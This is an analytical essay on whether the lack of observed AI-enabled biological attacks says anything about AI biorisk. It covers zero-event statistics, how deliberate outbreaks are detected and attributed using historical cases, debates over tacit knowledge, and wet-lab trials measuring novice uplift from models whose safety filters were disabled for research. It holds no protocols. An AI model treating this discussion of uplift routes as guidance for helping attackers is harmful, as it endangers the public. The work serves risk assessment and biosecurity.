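OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago, and nobody has publicly identified a biological attack that AI made possible. Four years without an identified attack rule out only rates above about 0.75 attacks a year. That is a very weak limit, since at that rate there would be a 53% chance of at least one attack in any given year. If investigators would recognise only half of such attacks, the limit doubles to 1.5 a year.

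Even four years may be too long a period to count. If we start in May 2025, when Anthropic first could not rule out that a model would help novices, we have about a year and a half without an attack, which puts the upper limit on the attack rate at about two a year. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, the public version of START's data, was last updated on 31 December 2024, so it covers none of that period.

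A longer record puts a tighter limit on the yearly rate, but only for the period before these models. START's database covers 35 years and contains no epidemic, which rules out a rate above about 8.6% a year. The table shows how slowly such evidence accumulates when the yearly probability is small.

| Yearly probability of an attack | Chance of 4 quiet years | Chance of 10 quiet years | Quiet years needed to exclude it with 95% confidence |
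|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 96% | 90% | About 300 |
| 0.15% | 99% | 99% | About 2,000 |

All these figures assume that attacks happen independently and at a constant rate, but real attacks don't. Binder found that attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons came in surges, most of which were the work of a single organisation, such as Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s or the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A run of quiet years may mean only that no such group is currently active.

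### Why the upper limit is not an estimate

Treating 3/n as a cautious estimate of the risk is a mistake, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Suppose an established dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The formula gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%. That is twelve times the risk of the old dye, even though nothing has happened to suggest that the new one is more dangerous.

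Winkler and colleagues instead began with a prior, which is what they believed before seeing the data. They expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, but they were very uncertain. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate of the risk was 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the upper limit. The two figures don't conflict, because the upper limit is the highest risk that the data alone can't exclude, while the estimate is a best guess that also uses what doctors already knew.

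When no attacks have happened, the estimated probability of one depends heavily on the prior. Statisticians sometimes choose a prior that is meant to be neutral, but there are several of these and they give different results. After four quiet years, one common choice gives a 1 in 6 chance of an attack in the fifth year, and another gives 1 in 10. Neither is a sensible estimate for a man-made epidemic, because under both priors the yearly probability is initially as likely to be above 50% as below it. Any estimate for such an attack therefore depends mostly on other evidence, such as how hard the laboratory work is and how many people would want to try.

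Using the upper limit to be on the safe side can also make a danger look smaller. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder, after the same screening programme had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper limit for the rate of false alarms would have put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, while the best estimate of that rate put it at 5.3%. Similarly, if START's limit of 8.6% were used as the ordinary yearly risk of an epidemic, an extra 0.85 percentage points from AI would look small. If the ordinary risk is really 0.15%, that addition makes it nearly seven times as high.

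Combining several upper limits, such as one for the number of attempts and one for their chance of success, also compounds their errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

### How long it would take to notice a sevenfold increase

Righetti's central estimates put the yearly probability of an epidemic-causing attack by individuals or very small groups at 0.15% without certain AI capabilities and 1.0% with them. How much would ten years without such an attack tell us about which figure was right?

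- At 0.15% a year, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.9985¹⁰, or 98.5%.
- At 1.0% a year, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%.

A decade without an attack is only 1.09 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would be 52% confident in the lower one after such a decade.

Each further year without an epidemic-causing attack multiplies the odds in favor of the lower figure by 0.9985/0.99, or about 1.0086. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 350 such years (ln 20 ÷ ln 1.0086). Even if the lower figure is right, there is a 41% chance of at least one such attack in that time.

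An attack would be much more informative than a quiet year. A year with an attack is 6.7 times as likely under the higher figure, so it would shift the odds toward that figure as much as about 220 quiet years would shift them toward the lower one. That ratio is still less than 20 to 1, and we would get this evidence only if an epidemic occurred.

Years without an attack count against more extreme estimates. Righetti's range for the higher figure extends to about 13% a year, and at that rate the chance of ten years without an attack is 25%. A decade without one would therefore be a reason to doubt the top of the range, though not to reject it.

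Counting smaller attacks would give an answer sooner. START counted 28 biological attacks in 35 years, or 0.8 a year. If AI had no effect on that rate, it would take about 12 years on average to collect 20-to-1 evidence that the rate had not doubled. Even a clear result would tell us little about epidemics, because most of the attacks counted would probably involve toxins.

### Does the absence of attacks refute the evaluations?

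People who doubt the evaluations can point out that models have scored above expert virologists for some time, and nothing has happened. Put carefully, the argument is:

1. Nobody has carried out a biological attack that AI made possible.
2. If the evaluations were right about the risk, somebody probably would have by now.
3. So the evaluations overstate the risk.

As far as anyone has publicly reported, the first premise is true. We can't be certain, because investigators might not recognise an attack as deliberate or learn that the attacker had used a chatbot. But a large attack that clearly depended on AI would be hard to miss, so it's reasonable to grant the premise for the sake of argument.

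The argument fails at its second premise. The number of attacks depends not only on what a model can do but also on how many people try and how often they fail or are stopped, so the expected number can be very low even if the evaluations are right. If AI had raised the yearly probability of an epidemic-causing attack to 1.0% as soon as ChatGPT came out, the chance of no such attack so far would be 96%, while the second premise requires it to be below half.

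Righetti notes that an attacker would also have to work unnoticed for several months, so someone who started with a model released this autumn might not be ready yet.

The argument does work against the prediction that AI would cause frequent attacks. Of the two imagined worlds, one had 100 secret attempts a year and the other had one. If AI had raised the success rate to 1 in 50, the first world would now have about two successful attacks a year. The chance of none in four years would be about 0.03%, or 5% if the increase began only a year and a half ago. So if successful attacks would be noticed, we are probably not in that world, and either fewer people are trying or AI has helped them much less. At the same success rate, the second world would most likely have no successful attacks in four years.

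Years without an attack are evidence against the more alarming views. Anyone can download a model that beats experts on a virology test, so it is hard to maintain both that many people want to commit mass murder with a disease and that only a lack of information was stopping them. But the absence of attacks is consistent with the view that very few people would try and that AI makes each of them more dangerous.

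Carus wrote in 2001 that it seemed increasingly likely that some group would become capable of causing massive casualties with biological agents. About 25 years have passed without such an attack. If the probability of an attack had been 10% each year, there would have been a 7% chance of no attack in that time, so the warning was probably wrong if it meant a risk that high. At 1% a year, the chance of no attack would have been 78%, and its absence would be only weak evidence against the warning.

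### Silence is not evidence of danger either

The lack of attacks isn't a bad sign either, though some people treat it as one. If the yearly probability is constant, a long quiet period doesn't mean an attack is overdue or make one more likely next year. Capable attackers could be preparing in secret, but the lack of visible preparations isn't evidence that they are.

If an attack would make us more worried, its absence has to make us at least slightly less worried. Someone who considers the 0.15% and 1.0% figures equally likely should be 87% confident in the higher one after a decade with at least one attack that causes an epidemic, and 48% confident in it after a decade without one. The second change is small because a decade without such an attack was likely under either figure.

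An AI company can't cite the lack of attacks as proof that its filters work, because there would probably have been none even without the filters. To show that the filters stopped someone, it would need evidence of a serious attempt and of what the person did next.

### The models change before the data arrive

The 350-year calculation assumes that the risk stays at one of two fixed levels throughout. But a leading model may be in use for only six months before a stronger one replaces it, and six months without an attack rule out only rates above about six attacks a year for that model. To get a tighter limit, an analyst has to pool the months without an attack across many models. That makes sense only if the models are about equally dangerous, and companies run new evaluations because they suspect the models are not.

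Pooling is especially misleading if the risk is rising. Suppose the yearly probability of an epidemic-causing attack starts at 0.15% and doubles every year. There is a 95% chance that no such attack occurs in the first five years, but the probability in the sixth year would be 4.8%, 32 times the starting value.

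## Secrecy, and attacks that were not recognised

The scarcity argument's second premise is that people who attempt biological attacks hide what they are doing, so outsiders learn of few attempts. Every list of attacks leaves out those that nobody noticed or recognised as deliberate. On average, the number listed is the true number multiplied by the probability of detection.

Suppose there are two attempts a year and each has a 10% chance of being noticed. The expected number of sightings in five years is 2 × 5 × 0.1, or one. If attempts happen independently, the chance of no sightings is e^(−1), or 37%. Now suppose AI doubles the number of attempts. The expected number of sightings rises to two, and the chance of none falls to e^(−2), or 14%. Someone who initially gave a doubling a 50% chance should still give it a 27% chance after five years without a sighting.

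Actual sightings are also hard to interpret. If the average is one sighting every five years, there is a 26% chance of two or more in a five-year period, even with no change in the number of attempts. A longer record could rule out luck, but it couldn't show whether attempts had doubled or the police had gone from noticing 10% of them to noticing 20%. AI might change both the number of attempts and the share that are noticed. If people who once needed accomplices could ask a chatbot instead, there would be fewer witnesses, and attempts could double while sightings stayed flat.

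Researchers can sometimes estimate how many events they have missed by comparing two lists. Suppose the police know of ten plots and journalists know of eight, with four on both lists. The police know of half the plots on the journalists' list, so they probably know of about half of all plots, which would make the total about 20. But this works only if the two lists are independent and reasonably long. Lists of biological plots are short, and journalists learn about most of these plots from the police.

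### What people saw at the time

On 17 September 1984, the health department in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, began to receive reports of people falling ill after eating at two local restaurants. The cause was salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. The department had recorded only 16 salmonella infections in the previous four years, according to CDC's *Case Study III*, a training document from the US public health agency.

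Local, state and federal investigators spent more than six weeks on the outbreak. They linked it to salad bars but found no single contaminated food that could explain it. Some residents reported suspicious behaviour by restaurant employees and by members of a nearby religious commune, the Rajneeshees. The investigators asked restaurant managers about disgruntled staff but learned nothing useful. They concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out a deliberate act. They recommended that food handlers test negative for the bacteria before returning to work.

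An investigation into wiretapping and immigration fraud at the commune revealed the cause a year later. Informants told the authorities that members had contaminated the salad bars to influence a county election. In October 1985 the director of the state health laboratory found a vial of salmonella at the commune that matched the outbreak strain. Trained investigators had arrived within days of the outbreak and had heard the correct suspicion, but they couldn't confirm it from the pattern of illness.

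In 1993, the authorities in Tokyo collected a sample of a biological weapon without recognising it. In late June, residents of the Kameido district complained of a foul smell from the headquarters of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later released sarin gas on the city's subway. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes what followed. On 1 July, neighbours saw mist coming from the roof and made 118 complaints. The cult had refused to let officials inspect the building, so the officials took air samples outside, found no obvious danger to health, and refrigerated some fluid collected from the outside wall. The cult agreed to leave, and when officials got inside two weeks later, the equipment had gone.

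The incident was largely forgotten until the sarin attack in March 1995 led police to investigate the cult's other activities. If the cult had never used sarin, the incident might not be on any list of biological attacks today. The public learned in May 1996 that the mist had been an attempt to start an anthrax epidemic. The local authorities did not agree to let scientists test the stored fluid until November 1999. It contained a vaccine strain of anthrax that is generally harmless to healthy people. The researchers also telephoned doctors at 39 medical facilities that served the area, and none remembered a case that looked like anthrax.

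In the United States in 2001, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and two senators. The first letters were postmarked 18 September, and officials took little more than two weeks to recognise the anthrax, announcing on 4 October that a photo editor in Florida had the disease. The sender made the investigators' job easier by writing "We have this anthrax" in the letters to the senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died.

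Identifying the sender took far longer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators worked more than 600,000 hours and considered over 1,000 possible suspects. They publicly took an interest in Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, but genetic evidence later cleared him. In 2007 they traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. The department concluded that he had acted alone, but its case never went to trial.

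The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), by a committee of independent scientists, found however that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it. The committee also couldn't determine what skills the attacker had needed, or whether the work had taken days or months. If experts with the actual weapon and seven years of evidence couldn't tell how skilled its maker was, counterfactual attribution from a weapon alone would be difficult, because it requires judging whether the maker had needed help from an AI model.

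The fourth case was an accident, but it exposed a state weapons programme. In April 1979, spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk after someone removed a clogged air filter and nobody replaced it. At least 66 people died of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Soviet officials falsified medical records and blamed contaminated meat, and that the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital files.

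The first public report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks, whose significance they had missed at the time (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*).

Even the US government didn't agree on what the accident meant. The US Department of State's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret 1980 document that the department has since published, records that most members of an intelligence committee thought it highly probable that the site had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons material but thought the evidence of current production was inadequate. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence,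 went further and in 1988 called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". An American professor who was living in the city at the time noticed nothing unusual.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992, and Meselson was able to take a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant, and that livestock had died further along the same line. This established that the spores came from the plant, but not how many had escaped. Meselson estimated the release at a gram or less, while US intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds.

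The full size of the Soviet programme came out because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a huge organisation operating under civilian cover. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet papers to show that officials chose to keep hiding the programme even after Pasechnik defected. They also misled one another, including the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

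### Who gets caught, and how long it takes

In Oregon, Tokyo and the Soviet Union, the decisive information came from insiders who talked, usually because the authorities were already investigating something else or because someone had changed sides. This suggests that detection depends heavily on how many people know the secret and what other crimes they commit. Detection is probably least likely when an attacker works alone, tells nobody and breaks no other laws. An AI model could replace a knowledgeable accomplice for this kind of attacker, although the company that runs the model may have a record of the conversation.

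We can't estimate the probability of detection from these four cases, because the sample excludes any attack that was never recognised. The cases show, however, that recognition can be slow. It took just over two weeks for the anthrax letters, about a year in Oregon and nearly three years in Tokyo. At Sverdlovsk, official confirmation took 13 years.

Such delays weaken the evidence from recent quiet years. The limit of about 0.75 attacks a year since ChatGPT's release holds only if the public learns of every attack immediately. If attacks took three years to become public, we would know only about those from the first of the four years, and the limit would be about three a year. Some attacks would become public sooner, so the true limit is between these figures. The record is least complete for the most recent years, when the models were strongest.

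### Evidence that someone has but does not publish

Attackers and governments that break treaties hide evidence of their wrongdoing. Police and intelligence services also keep secrets, to protect informants or a future trial. The US Department of Justice left information from grand jury proceedings and sealed court orders out of its summary of the anthrax case. Near the end of its review, the National Research Council learned of tests on samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The results were inconsistent, and the committee asked for a fuller scientific review, including the classified documents. *Anthrax revisited* reports that the Japanese authorities uncovered only a small part of Aum's programme and have published only some of the evidence.

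For outsiders, this secrecy works like a second detection probability. If the authorities notice 10% of attempts and disclose half of those, the public hears of 5%. The number of known plots could then double because a government changed its disclosure policy.

The missing cases may also differ from the published ones. The public record will make attackers look less competent than they are if agencies classify the most capable plots, and will make the typical plot look more serious if they announce arrests but not the many tips that led nowhere. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret files contain many serious biological plots or almost none. Agencies could help by publishing yearly totals, with a rough grade for how far each plot got, without naming the people or methods involved. Even people who can read the files would still face the problem of small numbers and would know nothing about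 the plots their agencies missed.

Laboratories and companies have their own reasons for secrecy. After a SARS outbreak that began in a Beijing laboratory in 2004, a joint report by China and the World Health Organization (WHO) left out two infections among the laboratory's students that February. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the laboratory's institute may not have disclosed them. In the 1950s, an American manufacturer's polio vaccine gave 37 people polio, and the report on these cases stayed hidden from the public and the health authorities.

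Scientists and AI companies may also withhold findings because publishing them would help an attacker, as with the grading rubric for Anthropic's planning trial. This is often sensible, but it can split up the evidence needed to validate an evaluation. A company may hold the details of what the evaluation predicted, and a government may hold the details of what happened. Neither can compare the two alone, and outsiders can't check the result.

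### How investigators recognise a deliberate outbreak

An outbreak is normally noticed when a doctor sees something odd or a health department receives more reports of an illness than usual. Epidemiologists then work out who fell ill, where and when. A deliberate or accidental release can produce a pattern that natural spread would not. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) reports that six people fell ill in two clusters, which followed the two dates on which a sorting centre had handled contaminated letters. At Sverdlovsk the clue was the line of victims downwind of the plant. The form of the illness can also help. People usually catch anthrax through the skin, so anthrax in the lungs is suspicious from the start.

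Genetic analysis can show whether cases are connected and whether the organism resembles one from a laboratory. In November 2001 a 94-year-old woman in rural Connecticut died of anthrax. *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001* (Griffith, Mead and colleagues, 2003) reports that samples from her home contained no trace of it, and that she had received no first-class mail from the sorting centres known to have handled the anthrax letters. But her strain was indistinguishable from the one in the letters, and machines at the regional mail centre were contaminated. If she had been the only victim, investigators could have compared her strain only with laboratory collections.

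Genetic analysis often can't distinguish a natural organism from one that someone has released. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues read the genome of the Sverdlovsk anthrax strain from two victims' preserved tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering (*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, 2016). It looked like an ordinary wild strain from Russia, although it came from the largest biological weapons programme in history.

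A genetic match can also mislead. In 1995 an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus was almost unchanged from one isolated in 1963 and matched a strain in use at a local laboratory, which led many investigators to conclude that it had escaped. But a nearly identical virus caused further outbreaks from 2000 to 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it. The scientists who had suggested a laboratory origin then reconsidered, and the source of the 1995 outbreak remains unsettled.

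Dhawan and colleagues have tried to make this kind of judgement more systematic. They counted 70 reported laboratory accidents from 1901 to 2024 and used seven of the best-documented outbreaks to draw up a list of 33 warning signs, such as an unusual strain, an unexpected location or a delayed official response. Each outbreak had between 13 and 19 of the signs. However, the researchers identified the signs from outbreaks whose origin they thought they already knew. They didn't score any natural outbreaks for comparison, so we don't know how many of those would look just as suspicious. They present the list as a way to generate hypotheses, and warn that it can't establish where an outbreak came from.

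When deliberate outbreaks are rare, even a checklist with a low rate of false alarms can flag mostly natural ones. Suppose 1 outbreak in 1,000 is deliberate, and a checklist flags 90% of deliberate outbreaks and 5% of natural ones. Out of 1,000 outbreaks, it would flag about 50 natural ones and probably the deliberate one. Fewer than 2% of flagged outbreaks would be deliberate, but every flagged outbreak would need an investigation that might take years.

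As of 2026, attribution remains uncertain even for COVID-19, the best-studied outbreak in history. The WHO's scientific advisers consider spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but they can't exclude a laboratory accident because they never received all the information they asked for. Better sequencing won't solve that problem if a government or laboratory holds the missing records.

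### Wastewater and metagenomic monitoring

Newer monitoring could at least find outbreaks sooner. In most of the outbreaks Dhawan and colleagues studied, the organism was circulating before anyone detected it. Wastewater monitoring looks for genetic traces of disease organisms in sewage, so it can pick up infections in people who never see a doctor. A programme that tests only for certain known organisms will miss any others. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and could in principle reveal an organism that nobody was looking for. This takes much more sequencing, because nearly all the material in sewage comes from harmless microbes, and an analyst still has to notice the few fragments that matter.

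It's hard to say how well either method would work against a deliberate epidemic, because neither has been tested against a known one. Neither would have detected the toxin attacks that make up START's entire biological record since 2011, because toxins don't cause infections. Aum's release in Tokyo apparently infected nobody, so sewage testing would have found no infections there either.

Monitoring can't supply precursor events, because by the time it finds an epidemic, any attack behind it has already succeeded. Investigators would still have to establish that someone caused the epidemic and that AI made it possible. But operators could better estimate how likely monitoring is to detect an epidemic by adding a harmless genetic marker to sewage at different concentrations and recording how often the laboratory found it. If they knew that they would notice nearly any epidemic above a certain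 size, a year in which they found none would be stronger evidence that none had occurred than a year without monitoring.

A city that starts sequencing its sewage will find outbreaks it would previously have missed, and some will look odd because nobody has seen such small outbreaks before. To avoid mistaking these extra detections for a rise in attacks, health agencies would need to keep their old surveillance system running alongside sequencing for a while and compare the results.

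### Could a large attack stay hidden?

One objection to the second premise is that secrecy matters only for small plots. A biological attack that killed thousands of people would fill hospitals, and no attacker could conceal that. On this view, we can trust the record for the events that matter most.

The objection is right that people would notice the deaths. An epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, the threshold in Righetti's estimates, could hardly escape attention altogether in a country with working hospitals and a free press. The Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed hidden for six months only because fewer than a hundred people died and a powerful state controlled the hospitals, the newspapers and access to the city.

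But people can notice an epidemic without recognising it as an attack. In 1977 a strain of flu that had died out two decades earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, which suggested that it had been kept in a laboratory freezer since then. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied this, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect their Cold War cooperation with them. According to Dhawan and colleagues, most scientists accepted the laboratory explanation only in 2009 or 2010. The release was probably an accident connected with vaccine research, but it shows that the origin of a global outbreak can remain in dispute for 30 years.

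The objection is therefore strongest for announced attacks and for large outbreaks of a disease that rarely occurs naturally in that place or form. It is weaker for a contagious disease that could plausibly have come from animals. If investigators recognised only half of deliberate epidemics, years without a recognised attack would be about half as informative. It would then take about 700 such years, instead of 350, to tell a yearly risk of 0.15% from one of 1.0%.

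The objection fails for smaller events. A single poisoning can pass for an ordinary illness, and a release that makes nobody ill may prompt only a complaint about the smell. These are the events analysts would need to count as precursors.

The objection does limit how much harm unrecognised attempts can have done. There may have been many of them, but very few can have killed large numbers of people, because someone would have investigated the deaths.

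## The laboratory bottleneck, and trials that create their own evidence

The scarcity argument's third premise is that most attempts fail in the laboratory, where nobody outside sees the failure.

Good advice from a chatbot doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory. A novice still has to pick the right materials, avoid contaminating them, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. One mistake can ruin weeks of work, and the novice may not discover it until a later step fails. A chatbot receives only what the user types or photographs, so it can't correct an error that the user hasn't noticed.

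Someone who tries to make a biological weapon in private and fails has no reason to tell anyone, and no victim goes to hospital. Companies may have records of the person's purchases and chatbot conversations, but those don't show how the experiment went.

AI assistance could therefore grow for a long time without visible effect. Suppose one person a year attempts an attack, with a 20% chance of finding a workable plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory. The overall chance of success is 0.2%. If an AI model raises the chance of finding a workable plan to 90%, the overall chance rises more than fourfold, to 0.9%. But the chance of a decade without a success falls only from 98% to 91%, so outsiders would probably notice nothing. If later models or laboratory robots then raise the chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 20%, the overall chance rises to 18%, and the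 chance of a decade without a success falls to 14%.

In this example, the danger becomes visible only after someone gets past the laboratory bottleneck. Until then, the record looks the same as it would if AI gave no help or if nobody was trying to build a weapon.

### Is practical skill the barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, is the best-known defender of the view that laboratory work is the bottleneck. She argues that developing a biological weapon is slow and expensive, and that the results rarely match the investment. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Success depends on experienced people's specialised knowledge and on an organisation that lets them share it. Her evidence is that states and groups with money still struggled, including Aum Shinrikyo, whose anthrax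 release in Tokyo apparently infected nobody.

Olvera applies this view to AI in *Tacit Knowledge*. Delicate laboratory procedures rely on muscle memory and on knowing how things should look or feel. People learn this from a mentor at their side, so a model trained on the whole internet would still have missed it.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. Its two main pieces of evidence are a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and a set of conversations with three models from 2024. Brent and McKelvey judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that a motivated user could already have got the help needed to develop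 a biological weapon.

Neither side's evidence settles the question. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can master difficult practical work alone, but it involved chemicals, which, unlike living agents, don't die or mutate when mishandled. It is also one success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, which can't show whether a novice could have carried it out. The historical failures happened before anyone could ask a model for help. State programmes were also meant to produce large stocks and reliable delivery, so they may have faced more difficulties than an attacker with smaller aims would.

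Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to describe very different skills. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak that SecureBio published in October 2026, sorts these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Running a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. The essay argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that those skills are common: American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms.

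Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learned it from teachers, whom an attacker working in secret would have to do without. The dispute is therefore about whether such a person would eventually meet a failure that takes expert judgement to diagnose. If so, the barrier would take years to overcome, and if not, it may take only weeks or months. Revill and Jefferson take a position in between, arguing that information and communications technology has eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge and left others in place. For instance, a video can show what healthy cells look like, but it can't give viewers feedback on their technique.

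### Staging the attempts

Researchers can't observe secret attempts, but they can stage harmless ones in wet-lab trials. Such a trial meets three of the four conditions for a good precursor, because the researchers see every attempt, can run as many as they can pay for, and measure the success rate directly. It fails the remaining condition because nothing in the trial is a step towards an attack. The trial is therefore a surrogate. It estimates only how much a particular model changes the chance that a particular kind of person completes particular laboratory work in a given time, which is the 1% in the example above.

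*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a task that took about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

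Participants who failed could try again, and one more in each group succeeded. That brought the totals to four of five with the model and two of five without, although the paper gives the second total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do alone. The team's observations are more informative than the totals. During preparations for the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The version in the final study did better, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

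The Los Alamos team concluded that their task had been too easy, because researchers can't measure a model's help if people succeed without it. They recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. They also doubted that such studies could ever be large enough for statistical tests, and thought researchers should aim for detailed observation instead.

### The Active Site trial

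Active Site's trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was about fifteen times as large. The 153 participants were recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Both groups first had four hours of training in using LLMs.

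The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers had the companies' safety filters switched off. They registered the design and main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks stood in for reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The final task was to measure RNA. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to find procedures themselves and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each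 task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI models and five without them did. The table combines that result with the rates for single tasks from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
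| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759). None of the single-task differences was statistically significant either. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), with the AI group succeeding about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in that task was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of many comparisons.

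The AI group made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. People had to pass each step of a task to reach the next, so these 21 results aren't independent evidence. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. AI therefore seems likely to have helped novices get started and advance, but the trial didn't show that it helped more of them finish.

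### What nine completions can exclude

So few people finished that AI would have come out slightly ahead if one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI more than doubling them.

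The trial does better at excluding a large absolute gain. By a standard calculation from the same counts, AI is unlikely to have added more than about 7 percentage points to the completion rate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the result beforehand. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, a gain of 15 points. The trial rules out a gain that large, but it doesn't rule out the ratio implied by the forecasts, which was a little over two.

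The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6% did, so the trial lost most of its power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group. The Los Alamos team advises choosing tasks that almost nobody can do unaided, but when nearly everyone fails, a trial needs very large groups to detect an effect.

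Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial and assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. Their result is still the best single estimate for mid-2025 models, and it suggests a modest benefit with a real possibility of none.

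The trial also supports the third premise for novices, at least over eight weeks. Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy. If they had been working in secret, nobody would know about those failures. The trial doesn't support the premise for trained people, who are likelier to succeed. Five novices completed the core tasks with only the internet to help them, so the barrier was high but not absolute even without AI.

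### One link in the chain

A bench trial can show whether a model's apparent knowledge leads to success in the laboratory, but it doesn't test the rest of the path to an attack. Active Site's participants hadn't decided to hurt anyone, and they were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. They didn't have to acquire equipment or materials, because the researchers supplied both, and they didn't have to release anything.

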